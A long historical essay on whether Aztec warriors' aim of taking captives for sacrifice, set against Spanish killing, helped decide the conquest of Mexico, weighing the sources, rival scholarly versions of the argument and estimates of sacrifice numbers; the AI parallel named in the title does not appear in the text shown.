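# Aztec captive-taking and Spanish killing: whether norms of war decided the conquest of Mexico, and the parallel with AI

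## The war of 1519–1521 and the sources for it

The Aztec empire fell on 13 August 1521, when an army of Spaniards and their indigenous allies captured its last ruler after a siege of nearly three months. Hernán Cortés, who commanded the Spaniards, had landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico little more than two years earlier with about 500 soldiers. Of the many explanations historians have given for so quick a collapse, one old one is that Aztec warriors tried to take their enemies alive, for later sacrifice, while the Spaniards tried to kill. Testing this captive argument requires knowing the order of events, how the Aztecs raised and armed their troops, and how far to trust the people who recorded the war.

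"Aztec" here means the empire and its armies, and "Mexica" means the people of its capital, Tenochtitlan, which stood on an island where Mexico City now is. The word "conquest" is contested. The historian Matthew Restall prefers "Spanish-Aztec War". Huber and Schwaller (2025) object in *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* that this name leaves out the Tlaxcalans and the other peoples who fought on the Spanish side.

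### The empire and its army

Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan, three cities in the Valley of Mexico, formed a league about 1430. This Triple Alliance subdued much of central Mexico, and by 1519 it drew tribute (regular deliveries of goods and services) from 38 provinces. It governed few of them directly. According to Martin (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the Role of War Captives in the Aztec Empire*, the Mexica mostly left local rulers in place, tied them to the capital by marriage and gifts, and posted garrisons and governors only in a few restive cities. Most subject cities also sent supplies and warriors when the empire went to war.

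Some states inside this territory stayed independent, most importantly Tlaxcala, in the highlands east of the capital. In *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, Cortés reports a Tlaxcalan commander's complaint that the Aztecs had surrounded his people, leaving them without salt or cotton cloth.

The Aztecs had no large standing army and instead raised a levy. Daniel (1992), in *Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs*, gives the fullest short account of how it worked. Every able-bodied man owed service. Each ward of the city, or *calpulli*, had at least one school, the *telpochcalli*, where experienced warriors trained the sons of commoners. The men of a ward fought together in units of 400. Twenty such units nominally made a division of 8,000, though many towns and wards sent fewer men. In Tenochtitlan the ward units formed four corps, one for each quarter of the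 city, each led by one of the ruler's four councillors. Contingents from other cities marched under their own banners and leaders, and commanders did not break them up to fill gaps elsewhere.

The warrior societies, of which the eagle and jaguar warriors are the best known, ranked above the levy. Their members fought as separate shock troops and also supplied leaders to the ordinary units. Nobles held most of the highest commands, but a commoner could rise through the lower ranks on merit.

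### Weapons

The weapon that most impressed the Spaniards was the *macuahuitl*, a flat wooden club edged with blades of obsidian (volcanic glass). It came in a one-handed version and a two-handed version about as long as a man is tall. No original survives. Aztec soldiers also carried bows, slings and thrusting spears edged with obsidian. Elite warriors favoured the *atlatl*, a hooked stick that extends the arm to throw a dart harder and farther. Aztec soldiers protected themselves with shields and thick quilted cotton armour. Many Spaniards adopted the cotton armour, and few of Cortés's men wore metal.

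The Spaniards brought steel swords, round shields, pikes, crossbows, horses and a few guns, both arquebuses (early matchlocks) and small cannon. Cortés counted six cannon, five or six handguns, forty archers and thirteen horsemen in one of his first big fights with Tlaxcala, so most of his men must have fought hand to hand. For the siege of 1521 he added thirteen brigantines, small sailing vessels his carpenters built for the lake around Tenochtitlan.

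### The course of the war

Elliott (1986), in *Cortés, Velázquez and Charles V*, dates Cortés's landing to 22 April 1519. Daniel, following the soldier Bernal Díaz, counts 508 soldiers, 100 sailors and sixteen horses in the expedition. The Totonacs of the coast, whom the Aztecs had recently subdued, soon allied with the Spanish. Cortés ran his ships aground so that nobody could desert, left 150 men in a new town at Vera Cruz, and set out inland on 16 August with 300 foot soldiers and fifteen horsemen.

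Cortés crossed into Tlaxcala at about the end of August, judging by the stages in his own letter, which include three days through Totonac country, three more across an empty plateau and eight in a single valley. Daniel's date of 20 August is therefore too early. The Tlaxcalans attacked Cortés, and the two sides fought several pitched battles in September before making peace.

Accounts differ on why the Tlaxcalans made peace. In Cortés's version, they fought him, failed to win and submitted. Tlaxcalans remembered the alliance as growing out of friendly approaches by their own rulers. Federico Navarrete compares the versions in Noticonquista (2019), a series of short essays by historians at Mexico's national university. He places Bernal Díaz between the two, since Díaz gives weight to both the fighting and the Tlaxcalan offers of peace. The alliance itself is not in doubt, and it lasted. Several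 thousand Tlaxcalans went on with Cortés towards the capital by way of Cholula, where the Spaniards carried out a massacre.

He entered Tenochtitlan on 8 November 1519 without a battle against the Aztecs. Their ruler, Moctezuma, received him as a guest, and within days the Spaniards took Moctezuma prisoner. They tried to govern through him for about half a year. In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a second expedition, under Pánfilo de Narváez, to arrest Cortés for defying him. Cortés marched to the coast with most of his men, beat Narváez at Cempoala in late May and took over his soldiers. Meanwhile Pedro de Alvarado, whom Cortés had left in charge of the garrison, massacred the celebrants at the festival of Toxcatl, and the city revolted. *Cortes Learns of Revolt in Tenochtitlan* (Fitch, 2004) reproduces the passage of the letter in which a messenger, sent from the coast with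 news of Cortés's victory, returns twelve days later and reports that the garrison is under attack from all sides.

Cortés fought along the streets and causeways for some days after his return, taking bridges and losing them again. Moctezuma died at the end of June, and Spanish and indigenous writers describe his death differently. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans tried to slip out of the city. Sentries raised the alarm, and the Mexica caught the column on a causeway. Cortés admitted to losing 150 Spaniards, 45 horses and more than 2,000 allies. Modern estimates of the Spanish dead range from 800 to 1,200. The survivors went north around the lakes with the Mexica in pursuit, and at Otumba they beat a large Aztec army that blocked the road to Tlaxcala.

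Historians disagree on the date of that battle, but 7 July is by far the best supported. Marco Cervera gives that date in Noticonquista (2020). Carlos Brokmann, in another Noticonquista essay (2020), gives 10 or 11 July, and Daniel gives 14 July. Cortés writes that he crossed into Tlaxcalan territory the day after the battle. An 1843 English translation prints that day as "Saturday, the 5th of July", which must be wrong because 5 July 1520 was a Thursday. *De Tlaxcala a Xochimilco*, on the Mexican government's history site Memórica, dates his arrival to Sunday 8 July, and that weekday is correct. Counting the marches in Cortés's letter forward from the night of 30 June also gives 7 July for the battle.

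At Tlaxcala some of Cortés's men urged him to retreat to the coast because they feared their hosts would turn on them. The Tlaxcalan lords instead renewed the alliance and took in the wounded. Smallpox, which had come to Mexico with the Narváez expedition, reached Tenochtitlan that autumn. The people of the region had no immunity to it. Estimates of the deaths vary widely because nobody counted them. The epidemic killed Cuitlahuac, Moctezuma's successor, within months of his accession, and the young Cuauhtemoc took his place.

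Fresh men, horses and supplies reached Cortés from the coast, and at the end of 1520 he marched back into the Valley of Mexico. A faction of the ruling house of Texcoco joined him, which broke the Triple Alliance from inside. Over the next months he and his allies took or won over the towns around the lakes. The siege began in late May 1521, with at least 900 Spaniards, 86 horsemen and an indigenous force that historians estimate at between 50,000 and 200,000. The attackers cut off food and fresh water and advanced along the causeways, pulling down houses as they went. On 13 August they captured Cuauhtemoc, and the fighting in the city stopped. Daniel counts ninety days of siege, but counting from 26 May, a common starting point, gives eighty.

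### What the Spanish writers wanted

Cortés wrote five long letters to Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor. The *Second Letter to Charles V*, dated 30 October 1520, covers the march inland, the flight from Tenochtitlan and the battle of Otumba. The third, which covers the siege of the city, is dated 15 May 1522 in MacNutt's English edition, *Letters of Cortes* (1908). No other narrative on this scale was written so close to the events. But Cortés had no legal authority for what he was doing, and he hoped the second letter would persuade the emperor that the enterprise was legitimate. He wrote that Moctezuma voluntarily became the emperor's vassal, which would make the Mexica who later rose against the Spaniards rebels and a war against them just. Miguel Pastrana Flores argues in Huber and Schwaller's volume that such a surrender does not fit what is known of how Nahuas (speakers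 of Nahuatl, the Mexica among them) understood rulership.

His numbers need the same caution. He describes one Tlaxcalan attack by more than 149,000 men, and says his own side came away unhurt from an earlier all-day battle against 100,000. He had reason to exaggerate the enemy's numbers to gain credit for his victories and, having just lost most of his army, to understate the loss. He also admits that he was writing without his papers, which he had lost in the flight from Tenochtitlan.

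Bernal Díaz del Castillo was a soldier in the same army and was present at most of the war's main events. His *Historia Verdadera* is an indispensable account of how the fighting looked from the ranks. He finished it as an old man, decades later, partly to win recognition for the ordinary soldiers whom Cortés's admirers had passed over. It was not printed until 1632, after his death. He is famous for his memory for detail, but he had read other histories by the time he wrote, and he too was making a case for reward.

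Both men, and the friars who came after them, had a motive to exaggerate human sacrifice. The soldiers could use it to justify the conquest. Cortés writes that the Totonacs begged for protection from a ruler who took their sons "to be slain and offered as sacrifices to his idols", and many Europeans thought such practices sufficient grounds for Spanish rule. The friars, as Martin points out, had to dismantle the old religion, and the worse it looked, the more urgent their work seemed. The exaggeration is sometimes visible in the sources, as in the Florentine Codex, a sixteenth-century Franciscan compilation with parallel Spanish and Nahuatl texts. The scholar Bernard Ortiz de Montellano noticed that remarks about cannibalism and the fattening of victims appear in the Spanish but not in the Nahuatl beside it.

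The number of victims matters for the captive argument because sacrificing tens of thousands of people would have required armies that sought prisoners. Exaggerated counts would not mean that the Spanish invented sacrifice. Huber and Schwaller also warn against the opposite bias, found among modern admirers of the Aztecs who play down the killing.

### Histories from the defeated side

Nearly all the indigenous written sources date from after the war, most of them from decades later. The richest is the Florentine Codex, which the Franciscan Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Nahua scholars over some thirty years. He wanted to understand the old religion in order to root it out. The codex's twelfth book recounts the war in Nahuatl. His informants for that book came largely from Tlatelolco, the northern part of the island capital and an old rival of Tenochtitlan. Their account is rather favorable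 to Tlatelolco's warriors and critical of Moctezuma.

Sahagún's informants were old men who had grown up before the conquest and were now speaking as Christians, to a friar, about a catastrophe that needed explaining. A frightened ruler or a run of evil omens gave it a cause. Some of the gloom may have been European. Restall and Amara Solari, whose work Martin draws on, argue that Franciscans taught their converts medieval prophecies of the end of the world, which the converts then repeated back to them. Martin adds that men who were alive to talk to Sahagún in the 1550s had been young when the city fell, so few of them can have risen far in its army. They may have known the aims of a novice, who was sent in to seize fleeing enemies, better than those of a veteran or a general. This is only an inference from their ages, but it bears directly on the passages about captives that historians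 quote most.

The indigenous victors also reshaped the past. Tlaxcalans had privileges to defend under Spanish rule, and claiming to have been willing friends from the first day helped them do so. Robert Haskett, in Huber and Schwaller's volume, traces a late case in which local documents credit a nobleman named Zacarías de Santiago with greeting Cortés in 1519. Santiago actually belonged to a delegation that visited the king of Spain in 1584. Older historians often accused the Tlaxcalans of deliberately concealing their war against Cortés. Navarrete attributes this accusation to a habit of trusting Cortés's letter over Tlaxcalan memory because he wrote it sooner.

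Historians rely heavily on two other authors for Aztec wars before the Spaniards came. Diego Durán, a Dominican friar who grew up in Mexico, finished his history of the Mexica about 1581; he wanted his fellow priests to recognise the old religion where it survived beneath outwardly Christian practice. Fernando Alvarado Tezozomoc, a grandson of Moctezuma, wrote his *Crónica mexicana* around 1598 and had an interest in defending his dynasty's honour. The two books match so closely, often episode by episode, that in 1945 the historian Robert Barlow proposed that both drew on a lost history in Nahuatl, which he called "Chronicle X". Most specialists have accepted some version of the idea.

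If Barlow was right, a battle that appears in both Durán and Tezozomoc has only one source. That source was written after the conquest, from the point of view of Tenochtitlan's ruling house, and many of the wars it describes were by then two or three generations old. Neither Durán nor Tezozomoc saw any of these wars, yet much of the evidence on whether Aztec armies killed or captured their enemies comes from their chronicles.

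## The argument that fighting for captives put the Aztecs at a disadvantage

Historians who blame the fall of Tenochtitlan on the way the Aztecs fought seldom spell out their reasoning. In full, the captive argument has four premises:

1. Aztec soldiers tried to capture enemies more than to kill them, in wars whose limits both sides accepted.
2. They went on fighting this way against the Spaniards.
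3. The Spaniards observed no comparable restraint.
4. The difference changed the outcome of the war.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. Aztec armies might have taken prisoners for generations but stopped within weeks of first facing cannon. Or they might have continued until the last day of the siege and lost for other reasons, such as smallpox and the tens of thousands of hostile neighbours who marched with Cortés.

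Soldiers and their rulers could also have different aims. A young man might want a prisoner to earn promotion, while his ruler wanted a province's tribute and did not care how many of its defenders died. Many writers say only that "the Aztecs" fought for captives, without making clear whether they mean the soldiers or the state.

Those who accept the argument disagree about how the harm came about. In the tactical version, Aztec warriors lost chances to kill Spaniards by trying to capture them. In the political version, Aztec rulers' idea of what war was for led them to expect the fighting to stop once one side conceded, but the Spaniards kept fighting. In the cognitive version, the Mexica misread the Spaniards from the start because they had no way of thinking about such an unfamiliar enemy. A historian can accept one version and reject the others.

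### Seized and then rescued

The tactical version of the argument goes back at least to *History of the Conquest of Mexico* (1843), by the American historian William H. Prescott, which became the standard account for English readers. Prescott thought the Aztecs went to war as much to gather victims for sacrifice as to enlarge their empire. He wrote that they would not kill an enemy if they had a chance of taking him alive, and that this saved the Spaniards more than once.

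One blow can kill a man, but taking him alive means overpowering him and dragging him back through the fighting, often with several warriors holding him. Meanwhile, his comrades can pull him free. Cortés had only a few hundred Spaniards for most of the war, so every man who got away mattered.

But a Spaniard whom the Mexica carried off and sacrificed was as lost to Cortés as one killed on the spot. Trying to take captives helped the Spaniards only when the man got away and fought again, or when holding him exposed his captors to attack. The tactical version of the argument therefore requires evidence of escapes and rescues, not just of many Spaniards taken alive, and some estimate of how many of the men who got away would otherwise have died.

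In the twentieth century the idea that Aztec war was mainly a hunt for prisoners became textbook knowledge. The archaeologist George Vaillant did much to spread it with his *Aztecs of Mexico* (1941). *The Aztecs Revisited*, Time's notice of the book, repeats its description of flower wars, recurring battles that some accounts describe as prearranged. In Vaillant's account, the Aztecs arranged one when ordinary war brought in too few victims for sacrifice, and nobody died in the fighting.

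The anthropologist Barry Isaac, in *Aztec Warfare*, collects several statements of the same view. He quotes Vaillant, who wrote "Thus in warfare the great aim was to take captives" and said that the short hand-to-hand fights did little damage to either side's manpower. The Mexican anthropologist Canseco wrote in 1966 that attacking Aztec soldiers cared most about taking prisoners and did not seek to destroy the opposing army. Ten years later, Monjarás-Ruiz made a slightly more qualified claim, that "in the greater part of the cases" the Mexica wanted victims for sacrifice rather than the enemy's annihilation.

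Isaac gathered these passages to refute them, and Martin has since attacked the same view. The passages describe how Aztec armies fought other Mesoamericans, so even if all of them are right, they support only the first premise. Historians who make this argument still have to show that the soldiers who met Cortés fought him as earlier generations had fought other Mesoamerican cities.

In the 1970s, Nigel Davies, a British historian of the Aztecs, counted their wish for prisoners among their handicaps against Cortés. Hugh Thomas did the same in *The Conquest of Mexico* (1993), a narrative history, but he also gave weight to Cortés's leadership, Spanish weapons, the indigenous allies and disease. This is a much weaker claim than Prescott's, since trying to take captives could have lost the Aztecs some opportunities without deciding the war.

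The military historian Victor Davis Hanson develops the contrast with the Spaniards most fully, describing the siege as an example of a "Western way of war" aimed at destroying the enemy.

### A war that should have ended in terms

The French anthropologist Jacques Soustelle made a different version of the argument in *Daily Life of the Aztecs* (1955). He agreed that Aztec warriors wanted prisoners, but he focused more on how their wars ended. In the passages that Isaac quotes, Soustelle says the Aztecs made war to reveal the will of Huitzilopochtli, the patron god of the Mexica, and did not try to force the enemy to yield by ruining the country or massacring its people. He thought nothing would have seemed more incomprehensible or atrocious to them than modern war, with its extermination of nations and overthrow of states.

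According to Soustelle, Aztec wars ended in bargaining. The defeated city offered tribute, the victors demanded more, and once they had agreed on an amount, the city usually kept its own ruler and gods. The Spaniards would not have accepted such a settlement, because they recognised only Charles V's monarchy as legitimate and only one religion as true. Soustelle took steel, horses and cannon into account, but he thought the two sides' "totally different concepts of war" mattered more.

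On this view, the Aztecs were waging what would now be called a limited war, which is fought for a bounded aim and ends when the enemy concedes it. The Spaniards were waging annihilation warfare, which aims to destroy the enemy's armed force or political existence, though not necessarily to kill everyone.

Soustelle's version of the argument does not depend on captives. Rulers who expected the war to end with a payment would have made the same mistake even if their army killed every enemy it met, and rulers who understood that their state's survival was at stake could still have had an army that always took prisoners. Evidence about battlefield killing therefore cannot settle whether Soustelle was right. That depends on what Moctezuma and his successors thought Cortés wanted, and whether they passed up a chance to defeat him completely because they believed the war was over.

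In *Religion and Empire* (1984), which compares the Aztecs with the Incas, Geoffrey Conrad and Arthur Demarest argued that the rulers of Tenochtitlan had built an ideology in which the sun would fail without a steady supply of sacrificed warriors. This belief helped drive the empire's expansion, but it also committed the empire to wars that became harder to win and less rewarding, and left it surrounded by resentful subjects and undefeated enemies. On this theory, the hunt for captives had already done much of its damage by 1519, because it had supplied Cortés with allies.

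Here the harm comes from the wars the Aztecs fought before the Spaniards landed. The same enemies would have surrounded them in 1521 even if their warriors had killed every Spaniard within reach. Conrad and Demarest's theory depends on a strong form of the first premise, in which captives are a reason for going to war and not just a by-product of it. It depends much less on the second premise.

Some statements of the political version are so broad that they don't mention captives. The University of Utah Press's description of *War of Conquest*, a book by the anthropologist Charles Dibble, attributes the Spanish victory to "differing concepts of warfare and diplomacy" and strains inside the Aztec political system, not to firearms. Almost any difference between the two sides could fit the quoted phrase, so the claim is hard to test.

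### Misreading an unfamiliar enemy

In *The Conquest of America* (1982), the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov asked why Moctezuma, with so many more men, did so little to stop Cortés. He looked for the answer in how each side handled information.

Todorov distinguished communication between people from communication between people and the world, meaning the gods, the calendar and the past. The Aztecs, he thought, excelled at the second. When something new happened, they consulted omens and precedents to find out what it had to mean. Cortés wanted to know what other people were thinking and how he could use it. He looked for interpreters early, learned which cities hated Tenochtitlan, and thought about how his actions would look. The Aztecs were masters of ritual speech, but Todorov thought that the Spaniards' arrival required improvisation and that the Aztecs were bad at it.

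Todorov's view of the war itself was close to Soustelle's. He thought the Aztecs could not conceive of a war meant to absorb them completely and expected a treaty fixing the tribute. But Soustelle treated this as a reasonable expectation that turned out to be wrong, while Todorov saw it as one symptom of the Aztecs' general difficulty in understanding people from outside their world. Todorov's explanation is a more serious criticism because it implies that the Mexica would have kept misjudging the Spaniards even after seeing a good deal of them.

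Much of his evidence comes from the chronicles' portrait of Moctezuma as terrified by omens and half convinced that the newcomers were gods. This portrait is weak support for a theory about how Aztecs thought. *Burying the White Gods*, a 2003 article in the American Historical Review, points out that Francisco López de Gómara was one of the first writers to claim in print that the Mexicans took the Spaniards for gods. Gómara, who made the claim in 1552, had been chaplain and secretary to Cortés in Cortés's old age and had never been to the Americas.

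Todorov was not much troubled by such doubts, because he held that a story contemporaries could believe was revealing whether or not it was true. The Brazilian reviewers Larocca and Fernandes (2013) describe his book as a moral inquiry into otherness, told through what he called an exemplary history, rather than as a historian's work. That is a fair defence of his choice of subject, but it does not help the captive argument. To explain why Tenochtitlan fell, it matters whether Moctezuma was actually paralysed or people only said so thirty years later.

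Michael Wood's review of Thomas's book, *The Conquest of Mexico*, in the London Review of Books, gave a more balanced description of the misunderstanding. Wood saw a legal culture and a ceremonial one that shared many assumptions but failed to understand each other. He suggested that Cortés may have mistaken Mexican courtesy for submission, or that the translation may have been at fault. Todorov's argument requires the Spaniards to have been clearly better at understanding the other side. If they misread the Mexica as badly as the Mexica misread them, misreading alone cannot explain why one side won.

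### Clendinnen's version

The Australian historian Inga Clendinnen rejected Todorov's explanation but kept the argument about captives. She set out her view in a 1991 essay for the journal *Representations*, "Fierce and Unnatural Cruelty", and more briefly in "Defeat", the last chapter of her book *Aztecs* (1991). The essay's title comes from Cortés's description of how his indigenous allies treated the defeated Mexica.

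In the essay she describes the ideal Aztec battle as a contest between worthy opponents, with the result already fated. It showed which city, and which city's god, had the right to dominate the other. Winning by sheer numbers or by a trick would have invalidated the proof. She says attackers sent food and weapons to a city they had challenged, because there was no merit in beating a weakened enemy. A warrior proved himself by overpowering a man of standing at close quarters and bringing him home alive for the god.

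By these standards the Spaniards behaved disgracefully. Clendinnen writes in *Defeat* that before they reached Tenochtitlan, the Mexica had heard that they attacked the unarmed without warning, seized and mutilated envoys who came into their camp, and rode into sleeping villages at dawn to cut down the people who stumbled outside. On the battlefield they killed from a distance with crossbows and cannon, and they ran from their opponents without shame. The essay dwells on Spanish marksmen who picked out great warriors behind the line, so that a man painted and dressed for combat could die before he reached anyone to fight.

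The Aztecs had missile weapons too, and she lists bows and arrows among those the Mexica used in the siege. She can show that killing from a distance brought a warrior no honour, but that doesn't mean Aztec missiles did little harm.

The siege offended the Mexica more deeply. Clendinnen writes that the Spaniards were willing to starve warriors and non-combatants alike into submission. For Cortés this was an ordinary military practice that put pressure on a whole population while losing few of his own men, but she argues in the essay that the Mexica saw it as the opposite of war. They had surrounded cities to make reluctant defenders come out, and they had destroyed cities, but in her view they had no experience of an enemy who set out to weaken everyone inside over weeks before the fighting was decided.

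Clendinnen also allows for a political version of the argument. When the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of the city in the summer of 1520, they had won by any measure they recognised. In her account, the new leaders of Tenochtitlan believed the threat was over because the expulsion was so decisive and because of what she calls Mexica "rules of war". Smallpox arrived in the months that followed, and she does not say what a more suspicious government would have done with that time.

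Her tactical claim is narrower than Prescott's and better hedged. She says the Mexica met most new challenges during the siege with flexibility and invention, but could not compromise on taking opponents alive to present to the gods. She calls this "possibly decisive" because so few Spaniards led the attack, and Mexica warriors repeatedly seized Spaniards whose companions then rescued them to fight again. In the essay she adds that the small Spanish force had no secure source of replacements, so an enemy as ready to kill as the Spaniards were would soon have worn it down.

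Even so, she thought the Mexica became less reluctant to kill on the battlefield in the desperate last stages of the siege. They killed the Spaniards' indigenous allies, as well as Spaniards they could not quickly subdue, but in her view they still gave priority to capturing important opponents. This makes the second premise only partly true and the size of the effect harder to guess.

Clendinnen describes how the clash of norms also prolonged the war, which hurt both sides. The Mexica grew more contemptuous of the Spaniards as they came to know them. The Spaniards seemed so treacherous, and so completely disregarded the protocols of battle, that the Mexica saw no point in negotiating and fought on long after the Spaniards thought the result was settled. Cortés, who had promised his king a splendid city, pulled most of it down to make room for his horses and cannon. The clash of norms may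 help to explain why the war ended so terribly, but it does not explain who won, since the Mexica were already losing by then.

She first disagrees with Todorov about the sources. The familiar story contrasts Spanish resolve with what she calls "the moral and cognitive indecision of the natives", and she traces it to Cortés's reports, which systematically exaggerated his control over both Spaniards and Indians. She sees the story of Moctezuma's terror as a way to scapegoat the man who had let the Spaniards into the city.

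She also shows how Cortés misread Moctezuma, who sent him a gold disk as big as a cartwheel and an even bigger one of silver, with envoys who made a show of belittling the gifts. In her reading, Moctezuma was boasting of wealth that nobody could match. Cortés took the gifts as a sign of submission or a clumsy bribe, and sent back three Holland shirts and a Florentine cup.

The Mexica in her account also behave like people who can recognise an enemy. Moctezuma sent painters to the coast to record the strangers' faces, ships, horses and guns. After the Spaniards took him hostage, he gradually lost his authority, and the Mexica replaced him before he died. After the massacre at the festival of Toxcatl, the Mexica knew the Spaniards were enemies and drove them out.

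In Todorov's account, the Aztecs fail because they do not understand whom they are fighting, but in Clendinnen's, the Mexica come to understand the Spaniards well enough to despise them. They go on taking captives even after learning that the Spaniards do not. They keep observing a norm of restraint (a shared expectation about whom one may harm in war, and how) when it is plainly no longer shared. Better information about the Spaniards would not have removed this handicap, because the Mexica took captives out of obligation to the gods.

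Her case is weakest in its claim that the obligation was so rigid. She admits that Spanish ideas had deeply coloured the late indigenous accounts. In one episode from the last days of the siege, the Mexica dressed a great warrior in a ruler's battle costume, the Quetzal Owl, and sent him out with the flint-tipped darts of Huitzilopochtli. The Mexica believed they would prevail if the darts struck their mark twice. His people thought they saw him take three captives before he leapt from a terrace and disappeared. The scene expresses the warrior ideal unusually well, but the Spaniards who were there did not record it. It is much better evidence of what the survivors valued when they told the story than of how thousands of hungry men fought in the ruins.

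Matthew Restall, a prominent critic of the legends of the conquest, granted in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that taking captives hampered the Mexica. But he wanted historians to weigh the culture of war alongside other causes. He observed that Spaniards and native peoples both killed from a distance, sometimes killed non-combatants, and staged public executions. The Spaniards, for example, burned native lords alive in town plazas. He also thought that the contrast in ways of fighting applied best to the Mexica, less well to the Mixtecs and Maya, and hardly at all to the peoples of the Andes. Since the Inca empire also fell to the Spaniards, taking captives cannot be the general reason why small Spanish forces overthrew large American states.

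## Why warriors took captives, and how many were needed

A young man in Tenochtitlan had his own reasons to bring home a captive, whatever his ruler wanted from the war. The best sources for these reasons are two sixteenth-century works. In the eighth book of the Florentine Codex, Sahagún's Nahua informants explain how rulers rewarded warriors. The other work, the Codex Mendoza, is a manuscript with pictures and Spanish notes. Nahua artists painted it in Mexico City about 1541, twenty years after the siege.

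### Promotion by capture

According to Sahagún's informants, a boy grew a lock of hair at the back of his head from about the age of ten. By fifteen it was long, and it showed that he had not yet taken a captive. He could lose the lock by helping other men seize a prisoner. Up to six men could claim a share in one prisoner, and after the sacrifice they divided the limbs in a fixed order, in which the man who had led the capture got the best portion. A youth who went on several campaigns without taking a captive kept the lock, and people mocked him.

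Taking a prisoner without help counted for much more. The young man went before the ruler, received patterned capes and loincloths, and gained a title marking him as a leader of youths. With his fourth captive he became a *tequihua*, or veteran. He then wore his hair in the style of a seasoned warrior and sat with the other veterans in their hall.

The Codex Mendoza shows this progress as a series of men, each gripping a smaller prisoner by the hair. The man with one captive has earned a flowered cape. The man with two wears a feathered suit and a tall conical cap, the man with three carries a butterfly-shaped device on his back, and the man with four wears a jaguar costume.

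The honour a captor earned also depended on where his prisoner came from. Sahagún's informants thought little of a man who took even ten Huastecs, a people of the Gulf coast, but a single captive from Atlixco or Huexotzinco, whose warriors the Mexica respected, brought great honour. The rewards seem to have been for the captor's courage, since a ruler who was short of victims would hardly have valued one captive above ten.

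Commoners had the most to gain from taking captives, because nobles' sons had rank by birth. Durán lists the privileges of a commoner who rose through valour. He could wear cotton, which the law otherwise reserved for people of higher rank, and keep his sandals on in the palace. He could also eat at court, keep concubines and hold land, and he no longer paid tribute.

Martin doubts that promotion worked like this. Sahagún's informants say the rewards were given at a ceremony where Moctezuma personally honoured all the warriors involved. Martin thinks this improbable with tens of thousands of men on campaign, and he suspects that the informants were describing an ideal. He takes their remark about the Huastecs as ethnic contempt, because ten prisoners of any nation must have been hard to take. The warriors in the Codex Mendoza belong to no recorded battle, and he suggests that their prisoners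 may be symbols, just as a burning temple stood for a conquered city. The painters also did not indicate how the generals in the same manuscript had won their posts.

These objections weaken the details more than the principle. Far fewer men took captives than went on campaign, so the ceremony is less absurd than Martin suggests. An idealised ceremony can still preserve the standard by which people judged a warrior. Prejudice against Huastecs is no reason to doubt a system of honours. Even if the prisoners in the Codex Mendoza are symbols, the painters chose to show a man's rank with prisoners rather than dead enemies.

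Martin's objection that the informants, given their ages, may have known only a novice's aims is more serious, because first-time warriors joined a battle only when a drum signalled that the enemy was fleeing. But a seventy-year-old who spoke to Sahagún in 1558 would have been thirty-one when Cortés landed, old enough to have fought in many campaigns. The objection is even weaker against the Codex Mendoza, because in 1541 many men who had fought as veterans were still in their fifties.

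Martin's strongest point is that warriors could rise in ways other than taking captives. Durán writes that the warrior societies also accepted men for "brave deeds", and that scouts and spies earned material rewards. The friar Motolinía praised the Tlaxcalans for their valour "in killing the enemy and in taking prisoners". But Martin grants that captives could bring a man promotion. Capture was probably the usual way for a youth to prove himself, though it is less certain how much it counted among senior commanders.

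### How many people the Mexica sacrificed

Martin's main argument is that the rituals needed so few victims that armies could supply them in the ordinary course of fighting, so no ruler or general had any reason to aim at captives. If the temples needed many thousands of prisoners a year, the rulers of Tenochtitlan would have had to plan wars around catching them. The argument therefore depends on how many victims were sacrificed, which nobody recorded reliably.

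Durán gives the most notorious figure, writing that priests killed 80,400 victims when their ruler Ahuitzotl dedicated the Templo Mayor, the Great Temple of Tenochtitlan, in 1487. Dodds Pennock (2012), in *Mass Murder or Religious Homicide?*, finds the same number in the Annals of Cuauhtitlan, a Nahuatl chronicle, so Durán did not make it up. But it does not look like a head count, because 80,400 is ten 8,000s plus 400, and both 8,000 and 400 are round numbers in the base-twenty counting that Nahuas used.

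Four men supposedly did the killing over four days, so each would have had to kill someone every seventeen seconds, day and night. The demographer Sherburne Cook allowed two minutes for each victim and set the maximum at about 14,100. Even that seems a little high, because four men working without a break at Cook's pace would have killed only 11,520. Another manuscript, the Codex Telleriano-Remensis, records 20,000 in glyphs, which the writer of the Spanish note beside them misread as 4,000. Martin also asks how the city would have housed and fed 80,400 prisoners, and what it did with the bodies. The Mexica remembered the dedication as extraordinary, so it is a poor guide to a typical year.

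Andrés de Tapia, who served under Cortés, gave a figure that looks more like a measurement. He described a great skull rack, or *tzompantli*, facing the temple, with poles running between upright posts and each holding five skulls pierced from side to side. He and another soldier, Gonzalo de Umbría, counted the poles, multiplied by five and got 136,000 skulls. They did not include the skulls mortared into two towers at the ends of the rack.

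Bernard Ortiz de Montellano calculated from the size of the precinct that the rack could have held at most 60,000 skulls. Tapia's total of 136,000 is hard to reconcile even with his own description. He remembered sixty or seventy posts. Seventy posts in a row leave 69 gaps, and with five skulls in each gap, a level would hold 345 skulls. The rack would have needed 394 levels to reach 136,000, and at 15 centimetres a level it would have stood almost 60 metres high. There may have been many more posts than he remembered, but then his memory of the number of skulls is no more reliable.

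Ortiz de Montellano's limit applies only to the skulls on display at one time. If the priests took old skulls down to make room, far more people could have died than the rack could hold.

The claim of 20,000 victims a year, still common in popular accounts, has an even weaker basis. Dodds Pennock suggests that it may go back to a letter from Juan de Zumárraga, the first bishop of Mexico. The missionary Juan de Torquemada reported in 1615 that Zumárraga had written of 20,000 children a year. Prescott, whose history did much to spread the captive argument, wrote that the bishop had given a figure of 20,000 victims in the capital, but Dodds Pennock could find no source for this version. Bartolomé de Las Casas, a friar who campaigned against the conquerors' abuses and so had reason to favor a low figure, called such numbers "the testimony of brigands" and believed the true figure had never passed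 fifty. Even Cortés wrote of only three or four thousand a year.

Adding up the victims festival by festival produces much smaller totals. Priests killed small groups roughly every twenty days. Durán gives a figure of about sixty victims for Tlacaxipehualiztli, the largest of the regular sacrifices. Toxcatl, the festival at which Alvarado later massacred the celebrants, had twelve at most, the autumn festival of Ochpaniztli had six, and some ceremonies had none. Martin uses Durán's figures to estimate that Tenochtitlan sacrificed between 250 and 300 victims a year.

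Dodds Pennock did a similar count from the Florentine Codex. She found 87 occasions for sacrifice in a single round of festivals, most with one to five victims, and estimated about 500 victims a year, with a range of 300 to 600. Martin cites this range in support of his own, adding that she allows that the number could be larger.

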